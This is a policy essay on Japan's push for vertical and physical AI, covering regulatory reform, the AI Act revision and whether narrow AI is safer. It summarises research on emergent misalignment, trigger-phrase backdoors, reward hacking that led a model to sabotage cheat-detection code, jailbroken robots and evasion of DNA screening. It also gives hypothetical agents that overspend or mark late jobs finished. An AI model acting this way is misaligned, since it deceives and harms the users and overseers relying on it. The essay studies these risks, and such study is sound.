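In October the government asked the public which rules obstruct the use of AI, and received 274 submissions. 日本時事新聞's *規制改革推進会議、5WGで審議開始 AIの士業活用や自動運転、答申は27年5月めど* (2026) gives the results:

| Problem | Submissions |
|---|---|
| No standard for using AI legally | 74 |
| Rules that don't take AI into account | 64 |
| Fear of breaking the rules | 42 |
| Restrictions in private rules | 22 |
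| Excessive burden | 17 |
| Limits on what AI may do | 7 |
| Outright ban | 5 |
| Other or no answer | 43 |

The first three problems account for 180 submissions, about two-thirds of the total, while bans account for less than 2%. The people who complained aren't a representative sample, but the breakdown is encouraging for the government because a ministry can often clarify a rule without a new law. One submission asked what safety conditions a mobile robot must meet in places where there is a risk of explosion. Without an answer, a chemical company may decide not to buy the robot even if using it would be legal.

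### Work reserved for licensed professions

Japanese law reserves some work for licensed people, such as lawyers and tax accountants. An expert panel under Furukawa's council began examining in November how much of this work AI may do. Its first meeting considered a paper that distinguishes both the type of AI and who uses it:

| Type of AI | Used by a licensed professional | Used by the public |
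|---|---|---|
| General-purpose | Usually acceptable | May break the law if it effectively replaces reserved work |
| Specialised in reserved work | Usually acceptable | Likely to break the law if replacing reserved work is its main purpose |

This puts narrow AI at a disadvantage. A company that sold the public a specialised tax program as a replacement for an accountant would probably take a bigger legal risk than the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that also answers tax questions. A tax accountant could use the same program to draft a client's return, so developers of vertical AI may find it safer to sell to professionals than to compete with them.

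The clearest precedent is the justice ministry's August guideline on legal services for businesses. It generally allows AI tools to help with legal research, contracts and staff training if the tools aren't designed for disputes and their developers take steps to prevent misuse. A tool that writes court filings or settlement agreements would generally be restricted. The Japan Innovation Party, the junior coalition partner, wants similar guidelines for tax accountants, patent attorneys and other professions by the end of the year.

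For physical AI, the question is often whether a qualified person must be on site. The panel's paper suggests relaxing on-site requirements where remote monitoring would work, and treats safety as the main issue for robots.

### When an AI agent spends too much

The panel is also studying contracts made by AI agents, which are programs that act on a user's behalf. In its example, a customer asks a shopping agent to buy earphones for no more than 20,000 yen and authorises it to pay. The agent orders a pair for 50,000 yen and the shop accepts.

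If a human assistant did this, the Civil Code would be a starting point. A contract normally binds the customer if the assistant stayed within the customer's instructions. Even if the assistant went beyond them, the customer may have to pay when the shop had good reason to believe the assistant had permission. But an AI agent isn't a legal person, and it is unclear whether the same rules apply. The customer, the agent's provider, the developer of its ordering function and the shop could all blame each other.

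The paper doesn't say who should pay. Officials want a person or company to be ultimately responsible, and are considering activity logs, insurance and the use of product liability law. Work on this will continue in 2027.

A factory's purchasing agent could cause much bigger losses by ordering the wrong steel. The factory doesn't have to wait for a legal answer, because it can set a spending limit that the agent's software can't exceed and require a manager to approve unusual orders.

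### What outside experts told the council

The council's first meeting lasted only 30 minutes. According to the minutes, as reported by 日本時事新聞, several of the nine outside experts who spoke were worried about practical obstacles.

Makiko Nakamuro, a professor at Keio University, said policy on physical AI was contradictory because the ministry in charge of investment promoted it while companies couldn't get permission for trials. Emiko Maruyama, a Keio law professor, suggested that AI agents ask a person to confirm before signing a contract or paying, though she said this wouldn't suit transactions that depend on speed. Kyoko Yoshinaga, also of Keio, asked for more sharing of medical data and a review of the laws on medicine, transport and workplace safety.

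Takahiro Sato, the mayor of Yamagata, said that licences, cloud services and security were very expensive for local governments, and that many official notices were PDFs that AI couldn't easily use. Yamaguchi's governor, Tsugumasa Muraoka, wanted national safety standards for AI agents. Akio Yamaguchi, the chairman of IBM Japan, called for Japan to become independent in applications, models, data, computing power, data centres and electricity. That would cost much more than promoting narrow AI alone.

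Hiroaki Kitano, who runs Sony's computer science laboratory, questioned the assumption behind much of the plan that Japan will remain short of workers. He expects AI to be better than 95% of people at 95% of their tasks before long, and said Japan should prepare for a surplus of workers as well as the present shortage. If he is right, rules designed only to fill vacancies could soon need revising again.

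### The AI Act and a stronger safety institute

Japan's AI Act, passed in 2025, lets the government investigate problems and advise companies but has no penalties. Some companies have refused to cooperate with investigations. A government working group published an outline of possible changes on 18 November, which 春夏冬 described in detail.

Providers of highly capable AI would have to take safety measures and report serious harm. The outline focuses on AI that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear terrorism, or that could cause serious disruption by behaving unexpectedly. The government could demand information and order changes, but companies would face penalties only if they failed to report or disobeyed an order. The rules would also cover foreign companies if enough people in Japan used their AI.

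Most vertical AI companies should have little to fear from this. The working group is considering exempting services that are low-risk by design, such as those with only one purpose. It is also reluctant to put the same duties on companies that only build another developer's model into a product. If a Japanese company built a nursing tool on Claude, most of the duties would probably fall on Anthropic.

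The group hasn't decided how capable an AI system must be for the rules to apply. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ operations, and laws in California and some other US states use a threshold of 10²⁶. The number of training operations is only a rough guide to what a model can do, so tests of its abilities would be a better basis for the rules.

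Companies disagreed about how strict the law should be. Anthropic supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, while Google opposed duties that apply before a model's release. SoftBank's SB Intuitions wanted the rules to cover foreign services too, so that Japanese developers wouldn't bear the costs alone.

The outline would also expand the role of the AI Safety Institute (AISI) but doesn't specify its new tasks. Furukawa's October paper suggests assessing whole systems, including an agent's permissions, identity checks and activity logs. This suits vertical AI because a safe model can still do damage if a company gives it access to the wrong records. AISI would need information from developers to do this well, so its usefulness may depend heavily on the new reporting powers.

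### The timetable

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Deadline for Furukawa's principles and picture of 2030 |
| 17 January 2027 | First parts of the privacy amendment take effect |
| By March 2027 | Policy for reviewing more than 16,000 regulations and ordinances |
| About May 2027 | Recommendations from the Regulatory Reform Promotion Council |
| About June 2027 | Wider reform package, leading to the third AI Basic Plan |
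| By July 2028 | The rest of the privacy amendment takes effect |

The outline for the AI Act gives no date for a bill. The prime minister's office expects the government to work on AI governance in more detail after the New Year.

The Regulatory Reform Promotion Council set its own schedule on 27 November. It has 17 members, and its five working groups will study robot trials, medical data, AI in the licensed professions and driverless taxis, among other subjects. It can publish opinions before May if a change is urgent.

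Soichiro Takashima, the mayor of Fukuoka and a member of that council, made a more radical proposal to allow everything the law doesn't expressly prohibit or restrict. This could resolve many complaints about missing standards at once. It would suit office software and warehouse robots better than medical devices, which could harm a patient before anyone had written a rule to prevent it.

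## Is narrow AI safer than general-purpose AI?

News reports presented Furukawa's pledge as a way for Japan to compete with the United States and China, not as a safety policy. Narrow AI can still be safer than general-purpose AI, but mainly when the system has few abilities and its one task isn't dangerous. Most of Japan's vertical AI will probably have many abilities, because it will consist of general-purpose models adapted to one field. Some truly narrow systems, such as models that design proteins, perform dangerous tasks.

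### Japan's reasons for specialising

In the second AI Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office bases its case for vertical and physical AI on Japan's workplace know-how, labour shortages and wish to depend less on foreign suppliers. A separate governance section covers AI's risks, including chains of malfunctions and autonomous cyberattacks, but doesn't list specialisation among the remedies.

Prime Minister Takaichi also treated the two subjects separately. On 10 July she linked the choice of fields to competitiveness, labour shortages and strategic value, according to the prime minister's office. To address AI's risks, she promised to review the AI Act and strengthen the AI Safety Institute (AISI). Furukawa, who is also the minister for cybersecurity, wants a budget for a 100-person AISI, 日本時事新聞 reports. A larger institute would be useful whether or not Japan built narrow AI.

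The ruling Liberal Democratic Party comes closest to making a safety argument. Its white paper lists safety among Japan's strengths in physical AI and proposes using robots for hazardous work. But these points are about protecting workers from accidents and have little to do with the dangers of very capable general-purpose models.

The Basic Plan works against one of the main safety arguments for narrow AI. The Cabinet Office wants to use vertical and physical AI to embed "agentic AI" in factories, services and infrastructure. Agentic AI makes plans, carries them out and revises them, so a system might work in only one industry and still have a lot of freedom to act.

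### The argument for narrow systems

The engineer Eric Drexler set out an influential version of the argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He argued that people could get superhuman AI in every field from a large collection of services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One service might design an engine and another look for faults in the design. Even AI research could work this way, with people deciding which new services to release. None of this would require the single machine that many people who worried about AI imagined, one that was better than humans at everything and pursued its own long-term goals.

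A more recent version is *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks. He thinks the main danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein structures extremely well but isn't general or autonomous, and a self-driving car acts by itself but can only drive. Aguirre wants governments to prevent systems that combine all three and encourage "Tool AI" instead. He proposes limiting the training of a model to 10²⁷ operations, limiting how fast a system can run, and making legal liability strictest for systems with all three properties.

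The film-inspection model from Matsuo's laboratory shows why a narrow system can be easier to control. It labels photographs of packaging film as clean or dirty, so it can make only two kinds of mistake. A manager can test it on 10,000 photographs, count both kinds and work out what they would cost. If the developer promised that the model would catch 99% of the dirt and it catches 90%, the developer is fairly clearly at fault. The model also can't email a customer or copy itself to another computer, because it only produces labels.

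Nobody can make a similar list for the nurses' tool, because it is built on a general-purpose model and can write almost anything. It might leave out an allergy or follow an instruction that someone has hidden in a patient's file. Responsibility is also less clear, since the fault could lie with the model's developer, the company that adapted it or the hospital.

A hospital can reduce these risks by restricting what the tool can do. A model capable of writing malware can do little harm if it can only save draft notes for a nurse to check. But this protection comes from the software around the model, and it disappears if an administrator later gives the tool access to email.

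### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

Fine-tuning a general-purpose model for one field can also make it less safe. Developers train these models to refuse dangerous requests, and further training can make those refusals less reliable. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues tested this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023) by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful requests the model complied with rose from about 5% to about 32%.

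GPT-3.5 is an old model, and newer ones may be less affected. But a company that adapts a model for nursing could easily test only its nursing skills and miss a change like this.

### The insecure code experiments

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues found a stranger effect. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and received code with a security flaw. The answers didn't mention the flaw, and the examples had nothing to do with ethics or AI's relationship to people.

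As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. The researchers also asked it eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for and what a bored person should do, and used another model to score the answers. In 20% of its answers, the fine-tuned model expressed hostile or harmful views, for example that AI should enslave humans, or gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

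They repeated the experiment with different training data to find the cause:

| Fine-tuning data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Insecure code | 20% |
| Secure code | Almost none |
| Insecure code that the user requested for a security class | Almost none |
| Insecure code only when a trigger phrase appears | About 50% with the phrase, under 0.1% without it |

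In the security-class test, the model learned to write the same flawed code for a user who wanted it, and its other behaviour stayed normal. So the flawed code alone didn't cause the bad behaviour. The most likely explanation is that when the user hadn't asked for flaws, the model learned to act like an assistant that secretly harms its users, and then acted that way on other subjects.

The trigger result matters to anyone buying a fine-tuned model, because a buyer who didn't know the phrase could run thousands of tests and find nothing wrong. The model trained on insecure code also gave more misaligned answers when the researchers asked it to answer in a format that resembled code. A vertical product mostly handles inputs that resemble its training data, so a few general chat questions may not be a good test of it.

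The effect varied a lot between models. It was much weaker in a coding model from Alibaba's Qwen series, at about 5%. In a version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026, the rate reached about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o.

### Later findings

No sensible company would deliberately train a model to deceive its customers, but this might happen by accident. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice on extreme sports. Their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, so choosing a small model wouldn't avoid the problem. Medicine and finance are on Japan's list of 19 fields.

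But nearly all the advice in those datasets was harmful. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples, and the behaviour appeared only when at least about a quarter were bad. A hospital archive with a few mistaken notes is therefore unlikely to cause it. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside the model linked to the behaviour, and a few hundred good examples were enough to undo most of the damage.

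*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a more realistic way for narrow training to cause wider bad behaviour. The researchers trained a model on programming tasks whose automatic tests it could cheat. After learning to cheat, the model also behaved badly in other settings. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider bad behaviour, much as the security-class explanation did for Betley's group.

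Vertical AI developers may well run into this, because they often reward a model for meeting a measurable target. Suppose a shipyard rewards a scheduling model for reducing reported delays. The model could learn to mark late jobs as finished, and it might become less trustworthy at other work as a result.

These risks do not make fine-tuning too dangerous to use, but they do mean that a company should retest an adapted model on subjects outside its field. A product's "narrow" label is poor evidence of what the model has learned.

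### Narrow models in biology

Biological design tools are AI models that propose new proteins or genetic sequences. Many are narrow, like AlphaFold, but a narrow capability can still be dangerous. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), Jonas Sandbrink argued that language models mainly help people with little expertise, while design tools could increase the harm experts can do.

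A protein model also can't recognise a suspicious request, because it only receives and returns sequences and has no information about the user's purpose. A general-purpose model can refuse a request when someone seems to want a weapon, but people have to provide the safeguards for a protein model.

As one safeguard, companies that make DNA to order compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues tested this screening in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). They used openly available AI tools to generate more than 70,000 digital variants of 72 proteins of concern. The screening software missed many of them. After its makers updated it, the software caught an average of 97% of the variants most likely to work, though determined attackers could keep trying until they found a design in the remaining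 3%.

Another safeguard is to leave dangerous data out of training. The developers of Evo, a model trained on DNA, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Samuel King and colleagues later used Evo models to design complete viruses that infect only bacteria, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025). Sixteen of about 300 designs produced working viruses. Such viruses could help treat infections that antibiotics can't, so a ban on all biological design tools would give up a possible medical benefit.

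Drug discovery carries a similar risk with chemicals. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described what happened when they made their company's drug-design model look for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. They didn't make any of the molecules, which would have been very difficult for most people to do.

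Japan's Cabinet Office plans shared drug-discovery laboratories where robots would make the molecules, which could reduce that obstacle for anyone with access. These laboratories should check users' identities and screen every molecule before making it, ideally with software that the design model can't change.

The planned changes to the AI Act could also miss this risk. The government's working group is considering an exemption for services with only one purpose, which would suit a tax program but not a protein designer. Limits based on computing power have the same weakness. ESM3, a protein model from 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the European Union's threshold for general-purpose models. The United States had a better rule until January 2025, when President Trump revoked a 2023 executive order that set the reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological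 sequences a thousand times lower than for other models.

### Robots

Robots can kill people without being intelligent. In 1981 a robot at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi killed Kenji Urada, a maintenance worker who had entered its work area to repair it. Larry Layne counted 41 deaths involving robots at American workplaces in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023). That is a small number for 26 years, and a big reason is that factories usually keep robots behind fences. Physical AI is meant for kitchens, shops and care homes, where robots can't be fenced off because they have to work among people.

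Slower movement helps a lot, because the energy in a collision depends on the square of the speed:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

If the moving part of a robot arm has a mass of 10 kilograms, it has 20 joules of kinetic energy at 2 metres a second. At 0.25 metres a second, the usual limit when someone programs a conventional arm at close range, it has about 0.3 joules, or 1/64 as much. But the robot then takes eight times as long to make the same movement, and slowing down helps little if it is holding a pan of boiling water. Cutting the power isn't always safe either, because a humanoid may fall on someone, whereas an arm bolted to the floor can just stop.

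Being narrow can even make a robot less safe. In October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her. It then misjudged the type of collision and pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Pulling over is usually the right thing to do after a crash. A human driver would have realised that she might be under the car, and a robot with a more general understanding of the world might have too.

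General-purpose models create a different problem in robots, because people can use prompts to make the robots do harm. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024), Alexander Robey and colleagues attacked three robots that used language models, including a Unitree robot dog. They got the robots to accept every type of harmful task they tried. A robot should therefore have limits on force, speed and location that don't depend on the language model.

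Furukawa has some relevant experience, since he promoted robotic surgery at Keio University's medical school, according to 日本時事新聞. In most robotic surgery, the surgeon controls every movement. That wouldn't solve the labour shortage in Japan's care homes, because a robot that needs its own operator saves little work. In the Basic Plan, the Cabinet Office also describes a looser arrangement, "human on the loop", in which people design and monitor a process while AI carries it out. One person could then watch ten robots, but might react too late if one dropped a patient.

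### Will customers want narrow systems?

Even if narrow AI were much safer, customers might not want it. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen made this objection in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). An AI that acts is worth more than one that only advises, because it doesn't have to wait for a person. It can also become more capable by choosing what to look up or which experiment to try next.

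If a shipyard's purchasing tool recommends 200 orders a day and an employee spends three minutes checking each one, the checking takes ten hours of work a day. A rival that lets its software place the orders saves those ten hours. The shipyard might also prefer one system that handles purchasing, scheduling and letters over three that can't share information.

Drexler replied that customers want results, which a good set of services could deliver without a general-purpose agent. The shipyard doesn't need its purchasing software to have long-term plans. It could also let the software place small orders and have a person approve large ones. If 5% of orders were large, checking them would take half an hour a day, so the shipyard would keep 95% of the saving and still catch the most expensive mistakes.

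This reply works quite well for autonomy, but less well for generality. Since 2019, developers have mostly found it better to train one large model on everything than to train a separate one for each task. The same is now happening in robotics, where π0.7 matched models trained for single jobs. Drexler's limits on tasks, budgets and deadlines are still useful, but companies will often apply them to a general-purpose model.

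Aguirre relies more on law. If developers had to pay for all the harm that highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems caused, narrow tools would become more attractive. This could work if competitors faced the same rules, but a Japanese company would lose business if only Japan adopted them. His limit on training computation also looks too high now. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which is less than a tenth of the limit.

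### Japan's effect on the race

Japan's choice will probably do very little to slow the race to build more capable general-purpose models. American private investment in AI was about 117 times Japan's in 2024, so Japan dropping out would barely affect the leading developers.

Japan is funding large general-purpose models and paying others to develop them, which a country serious about staying out of general-purpose AI would not do. The government may give the SoftBank consortium up to 1 trillion yen for a domestic foundation model. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative* (Chen, 2026) describes the aims as less reliance on American and Chinese AI and stronger manufacturing, so safety doesn't seem to be the reason for this project either.

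The consortium's model is unlikely to speed up the race much, because its first target is to match existing open models. Training even a later model with a trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, under a tenth of Aguirre's limit, although his other tests might still apply.

Japanese money contributes more to the AI race when it goes abroad. By the end of 2025, SoftBank had invested about $30 billion in OpenAI, nearly five times the maximum the government may spend on the consortium. Hitachi, one of Japan's largest industrial companies, works with both OpenAI and Nvidia, according to *Tokunaga of Hitachi* (Kurasawa, 2026). The government also plans to use "highly capable frontier AI" to look for weaknesses in its own computer systems, which for now means using foreign models. This is a sensible defence, since attackers will use such models too, but it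 gives Japan a reason to want the best general-purpose models to keep improving.

Successful vertical AI could add to this spending. The government wants sales of at least 5 trillion yen by 2030. If companies reached that goal and paid 20% of their revenue to foreign model suppliers, those suppliers would receive 1 trillion yen a year, as much as the consortium can get from the government over five years. Japan would then be one of the larger customers of companies building general-purpose AI, despite specialising in narrow AI.

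Japan could have more influence through its chip industry. Any international limit on AI training would depend on tracking advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply many of the materials and machines used to make them. Japan also wants to host an AI summit soon, where it could propose such a limit. So far, the government has treated Japan's position in the chip industry as a source of sales and bargaining power, and the Basic Plan welcomes growing demand for computing as a market for Japanese companies.
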